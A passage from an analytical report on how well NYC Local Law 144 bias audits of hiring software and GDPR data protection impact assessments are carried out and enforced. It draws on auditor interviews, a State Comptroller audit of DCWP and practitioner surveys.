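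The interviewees also knew most about employers that had considered an audit and little about those that had ignored the law. Auditors gain business when a law covers more tools, so they have a reason to criticise a narrow definition. The researchers also had a position, since some of them had contributed to public comments on the draft rules.

Groves and colleagues describe compliance as extremely low because they could find only 19 published audits. That conclusion is as uncertain as it was in the website searches, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it (null compliance).

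### Lobbying over the definition of an AEDT

The researchers also analysed the 46 comments that DCWP received in the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Software vendors and hiring platforms generally argued that the law was too broad and burdensome. They asked for narrower definitions, exceptions and more control over the audits. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team, and a vendor objected to giving candidates ten days' notice.

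Civil society groups feared that employers would evade the law. Many wanted DCWP to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use this condition to claim that the law did not apply to them. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and DCWP kept it. Few comments discussed the consequences for job seekers in detail, and labour unions were poorly represented.

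Interviewees who knew how the city drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves quotes one who blamed a "quite heavy lobby from the larger employment companies" for narrowing the scope. The comments and interviews are good evidence of what industry wanted, but weaker evidence that lobbying caused the narrower definition, because DCWP may have had other reasons and the researchers do not report interviewing its officials.

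The language on substantial assistance was already in the law that the City Council passed in 2021, although Groves and colleagues call it a last-minute addition. DCWP's rules added the three-part test that defines it narrowly.

Accounts also differ on why the law places its duties on employers rather than vendors. Groves attributes the change to lobbying. The research paper she led instead gives the city's limited jurisdiction as the main reason, since most vendors are probably based elsewhere. The jurisdiction explanation does not depend on anyone's account of private discussions, but both could be partly true.

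The definition led some clients to tell auditors that the law did not apply to them because a person made the final decision. Others asked whether an audit was worth the money, a question one interviewee called the "first hurdle". One auditor still advised clients to audit tools used early in hiring, because those tools determine who reaches the later stages.

### Getting data from vendors and employers

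The calculations in a bias audit are simple, but auditors often struggled to obtain the data. The vendor usually holds the records of how the tool scored or selected people but has no duty under the law to cooperate, so the employer and its auditor have to persuade it to share them. Vendors worried about exposing sensitive data or details of their products, and non-disclosure agreements with their customers sometimes blocked access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the records.

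Employers caused delays too. One auditor said some clients were "frugal" with their data until the first results suggested a problem, and then provided full access. Another compared the process to the stages of grief, saying clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepted the result.

Many employers did not have data on their applicants' race and sex, so they could not measure whether their tools treated groups differently. Some argued that their tools could not be biased because they had never collected this data. This is mistaken, because software can treat groups differently whether or not the employer records who belongs to them.

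DCWP prohibits auditors from filling these gaps with inferred data, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that some auditors still guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, which is especially unreliable in a city as diverse as New York. In one case, the client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half of the US population is female. If the client assumed this split for both the applicants and the people selected, the impact ratio would be exactly 1, whatever the tool had done. The interviews do not show how many published audits contain such guesses.

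These accounts suggest that a large number of unknown applicants does not always mean the audit was poor. The rules require auditors to leave gaps in the data and report them. Filling the gaps with guesses can make the published table more complete, but it makes the figures less reliable.

Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing which data to use. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules allow an auditor to exclude certain historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. The rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee said they would never do this, and the study has no direct evidence that anyone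 did. But a reader could not detect such selection from the published table, so a rise in impact ratios from one year to the next is weak evidence that hiring has become fairer.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) give another auditor's account in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company sells its own compliance software, and they collected and analysed audits while building it. They also list data requirements, data reliability and the impact ratio among the law's main problems.

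Interviewees disagreed about the ratio. Some praised the city for setting a standard calculation when few other policies did. One objected that auditors must use the results to identify the most favoured group and then make it the comparator, as the preprint of *Auditing Work* explains. In older discrimination analyses, the analyst chooses the groups before looking at the data. Picking the group with the highest rate afterwards makes chance differences look larger, because one of many groups will usually do well by luck.

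### Who counts as an auditor

The law requires an independent auditor but sets no qualifications. The interviewees came from backgrounds including software engineering, social statistics, human resources, law and occupational psychology. They described four roles, and some organisations filled more than one.

| Role | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Pre-audit adviser | Helps an employer collect and organise its data before the audit |
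| Auditor | Calculates the impact ratios and writes the report |
| Auditor with advisory services | Also suggests ways to reduce differences between groups |
| Certifier | Checks that an audit was carried out properly |

Interviewees disagreed mainly about whether an auditor should also give advice. Two pre-audit advisers rejected the title of auditor because they thought an auditor should only assess a system and never tell the client how to improve it. Another interviewee saw no conflict between auditing and advising. An auditor who also offered advisory services said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit.

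Both views have some merit. An auditor that cannot help a client organise its records may have too little data for a useful audit. But an auditor that has advised the client may be assessing its own work, and has an interest in keeping the client. Two interviewees noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US financial law, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Two pre-audit advisers said that broader consulting paid better than help with a yearly audit, so there is a strong incentive to combine them.

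Many interviewees had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Groves and colleagues also heard that some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that another department was independent. This appears to break DCWP's independence rule, but nothing would have stopped such an employer from posting the result.

Several interviewees thought the audits had still done some good. One said clients had begun to discuss the responsible use of AI and had gathered information about a system in one document. These benefits would not appear in a table of impact ratios, but the people who reported them were also selling audit services.

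### Audits that clients did not publish

These interviews are the evidence that some employers commissioned an audit and then kept it private. Groves reports "instances" of this but gives no number, so the practice could have been rare or common.

Fear of litigation is one likely reason. Nine interviewees called the four-fifths rule a flawed target that they had to address for their clients. An interviewee who had worked with a vendor said, "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". Other clients preferred to wait and see whether the city would impose penalties.

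The word "everybody" is an exaggeration, since about half of the published audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Companies may be more willing to publish a low ratio for one small group than for women or Black applicants as a whole. If employers tend to withhold the worst results, the published ratios will make hiring software look fairer than it is. Researchers cannot correct for this without seeing the unpublished audits, which the law does not require employers to submit to DCWP.

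## Audits and studies of the enforcing agencies

In the first two years of Local Law 144, DCWP mostly waited for people to report violations, an approach known as complaint-driven enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits state and local government, published an audit of how well this worked. The auditors judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

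### How the Comptroller audited DCWP

The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe its methods. The auditors:

- interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Commission on Human Rights and its Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which had agreed to give DCWP technical help;
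- read the law and DCWP's procedures for handling complaints and investigations;
- telephoned the city's 311 line, which takes complaints and questions about city services, and tried to complain about hiring software;
- examined the online complaint process and the call centre's records;
- repeated a review that DCWP had made of 32 companies with published bias audits; and
- searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover.

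Unlike the website searches and interviews, this design could test DCWP's work directly. It could not measure how many employers obey the law, because the auditors did not check a representative sample.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the main bias-audit firms. DCI earns more if the city enforces the law strictly, and some of the 32 companies may have been its clients. Law firms that write about the audit also sell compliance advice. But DLA Piper and DCI give the same figures for the 32-company review, and DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, so the main findings do not depend on one interested party.

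### Complaints that did not reach DCWP

Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to 311 never reached DCWP. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a page on a commercial compliance website, reports that three of the 12 calls reached the agency. Operators sent eight callers to the state's Department of Labor, which does not enforce the city's law, and told one to complain to the employer. RiskTemplate is a weak source, but its counts match the 75% figure, and Timko and Schmidt also mention the caller referred to the employer.

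Twelve calls are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of calls about hiring software, the true share misdirected could be from about 43% to 95%. Even 43% would be a serious fault in a system that depends on complaints. City staff also failed to record most of the test calls as complaints about AEDTs, so DCWP could not have found the misdirected ones later by searching its records. Filing online was little better, because the instructions did not explain how to file a complaint about an AEDT.

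According to RiskTemplate, DCWP received two complaints about AEDTs over the two years. An IT company's page, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the same number, though one page may have copied the other or both may have used the same summary. The figure is consistent with *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), in which the commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints about the law. A total of two complaints is harder to reconcile with Timko and Schmidt's statement that "many complaints" were unresolved or poorly reviewed, unless they were also counting enquiries.

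Lost calls can explain only a small part of the shortage. If three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, the two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts in two years. If 95% were lost, they would mean about 40. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received 2,494 complaints under its other worker protection laws in 2025 alone, according to its *Worker Protection Metrics*.

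A more likely explanation is that applicants rarely know they have anything to report. To complain, a candidate has to know that software scored the application, that the law required an audit and that the employer does not have a valid one. Employers are supposed to notify candidates that they use such software, but an employer that ignores the audit duty may well ignore the notice duty. By contrast, a worker whose employer withholds sick pay can see that the money is missing. DCWP received 160 complaints in 2025 alleging that an employer had not paid for protected time off.

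The auditors recommended that DCWP find out why it received so few complaints. Without that research, the small number is poor evidence that employers comply, because DCWP would also receive few complaints if most employers ignored the law and applicants did not notice.

### The second review of 32 companies

Without waiting for complaints, DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

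If all 17 were real violations and included the one DCWP had found, the agency detected one in 17, or about 6%. The other 16 would be its enforcement gap, meaning the violations an enforcer does not detect and correct. RiskTemplate describes the 17 as violations DCWP had missed, which would make the total 18 and leave the percentage almost unchanged.

The 17 are potential violations, and they may involve fewer than 17 of the 32 companies because one company can break several requirements. A full investigation might find that some of them are not violations. Whether an auditor is independent, for example, can depend on contracts that are not in the published summary, and many flaws in published audits do not clearly break the law.

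The choice of companies also limits the result. DCWP took the names from publications by Cornell University, probably including *Null Compliance*, and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Those publications had identified the companies because the companies had posted audits. The review therefore left out every employer that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be. It shows that DCWP overlooked problems in documents it examined, but it doesn't provide a rate that can be applied to other employers.

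DCWP had a formal procedure, the "Enforcement Workbook", and could ask OTI for technical advice. DLA Piper reports that the agency used neither when it decided whether the 32 companies had broken the law, and that the auditors presumed it had used neither for other companies. Cunningham and Witt (2026) add in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that DCWP did not consistently consult OTI about whether a tool counted as an AEDT.

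DCWP could have corrected some of its other omissions without technical knowledge. According to Timko and Schmidt, it did not routinely check whether companies renewed their audits each year or record the dates of posted audits. With a list of those dates, it would have known which companies to contact when their audits expired. The agency also did not follow up leads in federal discrimination cases or consumer complaints, some of which name vendors and employers that use hiring software.

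### Power to investigate without a complaint

According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's auditors found that Local Law 144 allows DCWP to investigate without waiting for a complaint, but that DCWP rarely did so. These criticisms would be unfair if DCWP had to wait for a complaint, as some discussions of the law assume.

DCWP's own conduct supports the auditors. It reviewed the 32 companies because they appeared in research publications, not because of complaints. When the auditors urged it to look for more violations in this way, it cited limited resources, not a lack of legal power. The agency also appears to open investigations without complaints under other worker protection laws. Its 2025 figures for the time taken to resolve investigations cover only those "initiated by a complaint", which suggests that others were not.

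DCWP can therefore start looking at an employer on its own initiative, but it is less certain how much it can force the employer to reveal. If a company has posted nothing, an investigator needs to know how its recruiters use their software to tell whether it uses an AEDT. WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, but it discusses this power mainly in connection with the city's Consumer Protection Law and does not examine how it would work under Local Law 144. The agency can also begin by simply asking for information, and an employer's refusal to answer would give it a reason to look more closely.

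### DCWP's reply

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, and DLA Piper, describe its main commitments and refusals.

| Subject | What DCWP agreed to do | What DCWP declined to do |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Publish clearer instructions, train staff across divisions and track each complaint from receipt to enforcement | Research why so few people complain |
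| Finding violations | Monitor the yearly audit requirement | Create a process for identifying potential violations beyond complaints |
| Investigations | Consult OTI, review bias audits more thoroughly, interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools | Fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found, though it may review some |

The evidence against widespread non-compliance is weak. DCWP received almost no complaints, but its complaint system lost most of the test calls, and its own review missed most of the problems that the auditors found. Neither could have produced much evidence of non-compliance even if it was common. The Comptroller's findings do not prove that non-compliance was widespread either, since the auditors did not establish how many employers the law covers. DCWP would have had to do some of the work it declined to do to settle the question.

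The argument about resources is stronger. Mayuga told the council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, which passed near the end of a previous mayor's term. The *Worker Protection Metrics* list 13 investigators in DCWP's labour policy office at the end of 2025. The office opened 477 investigations that year, or about 37 per investigator. It is unclear whether the office handles Local Law 144.

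But a staff shortage does not explain why DCWP did not use OTI's help. Mayuga said that the agency had worked with OTI on the rules, so it already had a contact there. Checking the dates on a few dozen published audits would not take many people either. The agency had a better reason not to investigate employers that had posted nothing, because it would first have to identify which ones use AEDTs.

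Mayuga and the auditors also described DCWP's educational work differently. Mayuga called the agency's approach "education-first" and mentioned public hearings, roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups, and notices to community organisations and business associations. The auditors found minimal outreach. Both accounts could be accurate if DCWP did most of this work while writing the rules or shortly afterwards. Cunningham and Witt say the agency did not sustain its outreach, which fits that explanation.

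The combination of accepted and rejected recommendations could discourage employers from posting audits. If DCWP monitors yearly renewals using the audits it already knows about, companies that have posted an audit will be on its list to check, while those that never have will be left off unless someone complains. Employers that made some effort to comply would then face more scrutiny than those that made none. DCWP could avoid this by also checking a sample of large employers with no published audit, but it declined to set up that kind of search.

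### Enforcement under new leadership in 2026

Shortly after the reply, at the start of 2026, Sam Levine became DCWP's commissioner under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had previously run the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission, a US agency that polices unfair business practices, and WilmerHale says he has a reputation for aggressive enforcement.

The agency's budget has grown quickly, but its staff has shrunk. In March, Levine's testimony on the preliminary budget (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026) gave a budget of about $74.7 million for the coming financial year and 484 authorised posts. His May testimony (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026) gave about $78.5 million and 561 posts, the most in DCWP's history. Meanwhile, the number of people working there had fallen from 425 to 409, leaving more than a quarter of the authorised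 posts empty.

Levine told the council that the first new posts would go towards carrying out major new laws. Local Law 144 also competes for investigators' time with existing laws that bring in much more money for workers. In 2025 DCWP secured $44.4 million in restitution for more than 24,000 workers, including $38.9 million in a single settlement with Starbucks over work schedules. Levine said in March that the agency gives priority to monetary relief when companies violate workers' rights. A missing bias audit leaves no unpaid wages to recover, and the fines are small, so a month spent on a scheduling case will usually bring in more money.

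Public accounts of the new leadership's work mention no Local Law 144 case against a named employer. In testimony in March and May, Levine named more than a dozen companies that DCWP had sued, settled with or criticised, among them delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, a storage company and a used-car dealer. Three are employment agencies, which Local Law 144 also covers, but DCWP accused them of charging job seekers illegal advance fees. WilmerHale's review of Levine's first ten months, published in November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities but mentions no case under the law.

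This does not prove that there has been none. Testimony to the council tends to feature the largest cases, and an agency can settle a small one without announcing it. The *Worker Protection Metrics* would not show a case from 2025 because they have no category for Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt write that enforcement actions during the audit period were "rare" and that DCWP did not check whether companies had fixed the problems. "Rare" suggests a few, perhaps warnings, although in September 2024 Columbia News Service reported no enforcement. None of these accounts mentions a fine.

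There are some signs that the agency may now enforce the law more actively. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an article in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's public employees, reports that Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasized enforcing existing laws. In early 2026 DCWP sent notices to various industries reminding them of their legal duties and the consequences of violating those duties. A similar letter asking large employers whether they use AEDTs would cost little and would provide information that outside researchers have never had. The agency has not publicly withdrawn its refusal to look for violations that no one has complained about.

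Cunningham and Witt warn employers not to treat the quiet period as a sign of low risk, because a structured review can find violations that individual complaints miss. The warning is sensible for a company with an expired audit on its website, but the risk for a company that has published nothing still depends mostly on whether DCWP decides to ask about its compliance.

### Data protection authorities in Europe

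The regulators that enforce the GDPR have stronger powers than DCWP and receive many complaints. Every EU member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent body that can demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines and order an organisation to stop processing data. It can open an investigation on its own initiative and must handle the complaints it receives.

In 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights published *GDPR in practice*, based on 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many interviewees said that their budgets and staff had not kept pace with their work. Handling complaints, including trivial ones, took up time they would have preferred to spend on their own investigations. Authorities also struggled to recruit technical specialists, who could earn more in private companies.

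Regulators have an interest in saying that they need more money, and interviews cannot show how much enforcement the shortages prevented. By their accounts, some European authorities received so many complaints that they had little time to look for unreported violations, whereas New York's DCWP received too few complaints to learn about violations. In both systems, an organisation could break a rule with little risk of a check if the people affected could not see the violation.

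According to the European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR, data protection authorities were together receiving more than 100,000 complaints a year. Since the law began to apply in 2018, they had opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative, or very roughly one for every 30 complaints, and imposed more than 6,680 fines totalling about €4.2 billion.

These totals are more than two years old, and a few very large cases account for most of the money. Ireland's authority, which supervises many of the big American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, accounted for about €2.8 billion, or two-thirds of the total. An average fine calculated from these figures would therefore be a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary bank or employer.

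The Commission's totals also cover every kind of GDPR violation, from data leaks to unwanted marketing. They show that Europe's authorities act much more often than DCWP has under Local Law 144, but they do not show that those authorities check the duties on automated decisions more closely. A missing DPIA is especially easy to overlook because the people whose data an organisation processes rarely know whether one exists.

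## Surveys and interviews on data protection impact assessments

Organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, so most researchers have surveyed or interviewed the professionals who write them. One regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), examined 79 DPIAs in 2024 and found that 37 did not properly assess the risks to the people whose data the organisation was using.

### How an organisation decides whether it needs a DPIA

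An organisation usually decides whether its processing is risky enough to require a DPIA through a short check called a threshold assessment:

1. It describes what it plans to do, including whose data it will use and why.
2. It compares the plan with three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA under the GDPR. These are large-scale use of sensitive data, large-scale monitoring of public places, and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.
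3. It checks its national regulator's list of other processing that requires a DPIA.
4. If the answer is still unclear, it counts how many of nine warning signs apply. The EU's data protection authorities set these out in joint guidelines in 2017. They include scoring people, using sensitive data, using new technology and processing data about vulnerable people. Two or more signs usually mean that the organisation needs a DPIA.
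5. If it decides that it does not need one, it should record its reasons and can then go ahead.

The DPIA rule on automated evaluation covers more than Article 22 because it does not require the decision to rest solely on the software. An employer whose recruiters approve every recommendation the software makes might fall outside Article 22 and still need a DPIA.

Nobody outside the organisation has to approve the result of the threshold assessment, and a few ticked boxes can decide it. In 2020 an EU body planned to collect information about COVID-19 symptoms among its staff and the people they lived with. It ticked only one warning sign, sensitive data, and did not carry out a DPIA. The EDPS pointed out that children in those households could count as vulnerable, and that symptoms might automatically bar an employee from the office. Either point would have added a second warning sign. The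 EDPS did not say that the body's answer was wrong, but the body gave no reasons on the form, so a reader could not tell whether anyone had considered these points. Another body ticked "no" for every warning sign and wrote nothing else.

### What the document must contain

The table shows what the four required parts of a DPIA might cover for an employer that plans to use software to score CVs.

| Required part | What the employer might have to cover |
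|---|---|
| Description of the processing and its purpose | Which data the software reads, how it produces a score and who sees the result |
| Necessity and proportionality | Whether the employer could fill its jobs in a less intrusive way, and whether the benefits justify the effect on applicants |
| Risks to people's rights and freedoms | Whether the software could wrongly reject qualified applicants or disadvantage some groups |
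| Measures to reduce the risks | Human review of rejections, tests for bias and limits on how long the employer keeps the scores |

A DPIA must assess the risks to applicants. One that covers only fines, lawsuits or bad publicity for the employer does not meet the requirement. The assessment must also look beyond hackers and software faults, because a system that works as planned can still harm people.

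The organisation must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one. The officer, often an employee, advises on data protection law and monitors compliance with it. Where appropriate, the organisation must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It must review the DPIA when the risks change.

### When it must consult the regulator

The duty to consult depends on the organisation's own judgement of how much risk remains after its safeguards. An organisation that expects its safeguards to work can therefore complete the procedure without the regulator learning about the system. The regulator can demand to see a DPIA, but it must first know or suspect that the system exists.

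Organisations also have a practical reason to rate the remaining risk as acceptable, because consulting the regulator can take up to 14 weeks, and the regulator can pause that period while it waits for information. In the 2020 survey, one data protection officer told the EDPS that colleagues toned down the risks or chose safeguards for the institution's convenience, and did not document those decisions.

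Organisations that share responsibility for a system cannot leave the consultation to one of them. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the EDPS whether one authority could consult on behalf of all the banking supervisors that jointly use certain data. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a national supervisor's consultation with its own regulator does not replace the ECB's duty to consult the EDPS.

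### The EDPS surveys of EU institutions

The EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies, from the European Commission to small specialist offices. The GDPR does not apply to them directly, but Articles 39 and 40 of a parallel law, Regulation 2018/1725, impose the same duties on DPIAs and prior consultation. Data protection officers of several EU institutions note in their *Response to the Public Consultation of the European Data Protection Board* (2026) that the two laws have identical principles and that lawmakers intended them to be interpreted uniformly.

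The EDPS surveyed these bodies in 2020 and again in 2024. The 2024 results are preliminary findings that García Sánchez (2024) presented in *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | 40 that replied | 72 |
| Bodies without a completed DPIA | More than half | Up to 31 (43%) |
| Completed DPIAs | 17 sent to the EDPS | 242 carried out since 2018 |
| DPIAs the EDPS read | 17 | 79 |
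| Prior consultations | No count given | No count given, but fewer than the EDPS expected |

The number of DPIAs clearly grew, but García Sánchez overstates the increase by comparing 17 in 2020 with a later total of 242. The 17 were the finished DPIAs that the EDPS received when it asked each body for its two most recent ones. Four bodies had completed more than two, so the true total was probably higher. Some of the growth also had a legal cause, because systems that the EDPS had already checked under the previous law had a grace period until the end of 2020, and their owners did not need a DPIA at the time of the first survey.

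Three of the 72 bodies had each completed more than 20 DPIAs by 2024, and together they accounted for at least a quarter of the total. Forty-one bodies had completed one or none. The count of 31 bodies without a DPIA is a maximum, because it appears to include some whose only DPIAs were of a kind the EDPS had not asked for.

These 31 bodies did not necessarily break the law. A small agency may have no high-risk processing, and the EDPS saw no structural problem in how bodies recognised or interpreted risks at the threshold stage. But only 12 bodies said they routinely carried out a threshold assessment for each new kind of processing. For the others, the absence of a DPIA could mean that the risk was low or that nobody had checked. This is another case of null compliance, although here the regulator has the power to find out which explanation is correct.

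The survey also left out some of the most sensitive systems. The EDPS limited its final report to administrative data and excluded police and criminal justice work by bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency.

### What the EDPS found in the documents

In 2024 the EDPS asked each body for its last two DPIAs in which it had decided not to consult the regulator. It asked for ten each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's secretariat. Because the EDPS set the rule, the bodies could not simply send their best work. Of the 79 DPIAs it received:

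- 37 (47%) did not adequately assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- 15 (19%), from nine bodies, lacked the minimum content on necessity and proportionality;
- 45 (57%) recorded some input from the data protection officer; and
- three (4%) recorded that the body had consulted representatives of the people affected.

Many bodies had relied on methods designed for information security. These help judge whether someone might steal or lose data, but not whether correct use of the data could harm people. The 2020 survey had already found this weakness. Several institutions had assessed security cameras on the likely routes of political demonstrations, and almost all failed to mention that the cameras might discourage people from protesting.

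In other cases a body identified a risk in the threshold assessment but left it out of the DPIA, or scored risks numerically without explaining the scores. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any. García Sánchez attributes many of these faults to poor templates. The best results came from checklists with full instructions and examples, especially those that required a reason for each answer.

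The findings also cast doubt on how bodies decided whether to consult the EDPS. In all 79 cases, the body had decided that it did not need to. In the 37 with an inadequate risk assessment, it had no sound basis for that decision, although the remaining risk may still have been low in some. Several bodies said they had never consulted the EDPS because their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Two had relied on DPIAs by other institutions, and some had asked for advice informally. The EDPS had not expected many formal consultations, but had expected "definitely more than the ones received".

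This is the best available evidence on the quality of DPIAs, because a regulator read the documents and applied the legal standard. But it can't be used to estimate a rate for private companies. EU institutions might do better than an ordinary company because they have data protection officers and a regulator that supervises only them. On the other hand, a bank or technology company that routinely handles personal data may have more expertise than a small EU agency that has written one DPIA in six years.

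### A survey and interviews with practitioners

Evidence from companies and national public bodies comes mainly from two small studies carried out in spring 2025.

For the survey in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026) invited people who had taken part in a DPIA to complete an anonymous online questionnaire. They recruited through professional associations, their own contacts and social media such as LinkedIn. They received 30 responses and discarded one because its answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 29 respondents, 38% were data protection officers and 62% worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

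*The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries. The researchers found them through their own networks and through recommendations from earlier interviewees. Nineteen worked in European countries, among which the researchers counted Russia and Turkey. Some therefore described privacy assessments under other laws, or voluntary ones, and not only DPIAs under the GDPR.

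#### Ad hoc methods

Both studies found that organisations mostly devise their own methods. Among Hansen and colleagues' respondents, 55% used a tool or method that their organisation had developed, another 10% had adapted a template or guideline, and 17% used an existing template unchanged. Of the 26 professionals interviewed, 14 had developed their own method. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that the GDPR made the assessments a formal duty but did not make them uniform.

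The GDPR does not prescribe a method for DPIAs, so organisations can use their own, which may suit them better than a generic form. But two organisations with different methods can reach different conclusions about the same system, especially in the threshold assessment. In the survey, 45% of respondents carried out a full DPIA for about a quarter of the processes they screened, while 7% did so for all of them. This may reflect differences in their systems, their standards, or both.

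Two interviewees explained how a threshold assessment can go wrong. Someone who does not understand a project may fill in the form incorrectly, so that it shows little or no risk. The questions can also be too broad. If a form asks whether a project uses personal data, staff may answer "no" and avoid a DPIA, even if the project handles information that legally counts as personal data. Asking about specific types, such as names or fingerprints, makes that mistake harder to make.

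The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a draft common DPIA template on 14 April 2026 and invited comments until 9 June, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). The template has set fields for the main elements of Article 35, which should reduce omissions such as a missing section on proportionality. It will not ensure that the answers are correct, or help when an organisation has wrongly decided it does not need a DPIA.

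#### The people affected

Of the 21 interviewees who discussed consulting the people whose data is used, 11 said that this rarely or never happened, and five said that they did it. One had never done so because clients saw no reason to. Others mentioned confidentiality, or the expense of consulting what might be millions of people. Six treated an employee council as representing the people affected, which makes sense for software that monitors staff but not for software that scores customers.

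The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", so skipping it is not always a breach. But the lack of consultation may help explain why so many DPIAs focus on the organisation. Several of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees complained that assessments dealt with risks to the company instead of risks to individuals. An employer that never speaks to applicants may not realise, for example, that its software penalises people who took time off to care for a relative.

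#### Timing and follow-up

Several interviewees said that organisations usually treat DPIAs as an afterthought and write them when the system is harder to change. One said that clients finish the document, set it aside and forget it. Others had no way of checking whether clients had introduced the recommended safeguards. These accounts suggest that even a well-written DPIA may have little effect on the system.

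Hansen and colleagues asked when organisations review their DPIAs, and 59% of respondents said they did so after a change to the process. The researchers suggest that, on a strict reading of the GDPR, the other 41% would be breaking the law. That reading is too strict for estimating non-compliance, because the GDPR requires a review when the *risk* changes, which not every change to a process causes, and some of the 41% may review their DPIAs every year instead. The two respondents (7%) who never review theirs are a clearer sign of a problem.

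#### Who does the work

Data protection officers are supposed to advise on a DPIA while the organisation remains responsible for it, but in practice they often do much of the work. In 45% of the organisations that Hansen and colleagues surveyed, the officer's decision helped determine whether a full DPIA was necessary. In the EDPS's 2020 survey, 11 officers said they helped draft DPIAs, and some complained that managers expected them to make the decisions as well.

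An officer who drafts a DPIA and then advises on whether it is adequate is checking their own work, much like a bias auditor who has advised the client. But without the officer's help, some organisations would have nobody who knows how to write one. One interviewee said that in "99% of the cases" organisations assign data protection to a single person. The percentage is a figure of speech, but small organisations plausibly have this problem.

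### Why practitioners' answers probably overstate compliance

These studies could not detect an organisation that ignores the duty altogether. Hansen and colleagues wanted responses from people who had taken part in a DPIA, and Wairimu and colleagues selected people with experience of privacy assessments. If 100 companies need a DPIA and only 40 write one, a survey that recruits from those 40 will find that every company in its sample has written one.

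People who answer such a survey also tend to care about the subject. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents were probably more involved with data protection than the average member of an organisation. The large share of big employers in the sample also suggests this, since they can more easily afford specialist staff.

Respondents may also describe their own work too favourably. The table compares what they reported with what the EDPS found in documents from EU institutions.

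| | Reported by practitioners (29 responses) | Found by the EDPS (79 DPIAs) |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer took part | More than four-fifths of teams | Input recorded in 57% |
| Representatives of the people affected took part | 17% of teams | Consultation recorded in 4% |
| Quality | 28 of 29 rated their DPIAs acceptable or better | 47% fell short on risks to people |

The practitioners' answers are more favourable in every row. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked for different organisations and a team may consult someone without recording it. Even so, people who write DPIAs are poorly placed to judge their quality. In the other study, 12 of the 26 interviewees had no explicit criteria for deciding whether an assessment was good enough.

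The studies are biased in more than one direction. Many interviewees were consultants, who see organisations that need help and earn money by providing it, so they may describe ordinary practice as worse than it is. The studies almost certainly overstate how many organisations carry out DPIAs, but it is less clear whether they overstate or understate the quality of those DPIAs.

### How little research there is

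Earlier research includes few quantitative studies of how organisations use privacy assessments in practice. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) searched four research databases in November 2023 for studies on the subject and narrowed 746 records to 45 studies from around the world. Thirty reported original research, and only four of those were quantitative. Two of the four date from 2013 and 2014, before the GDPR applied.

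Most of the original research consisted of case studies, interviews and focus groups. Iwaya and colleagues found that many of these did not properly explain how the researchers had collected or analysed their data. Some of the 45 studies were opinion pieces or accounts by companies such as Nokia and Vodafone of their own procedures. The studies describe many of the same faults that the EDPS found, including late assessments and a focus on risks to the organisation, but they do not show how common those faults are.

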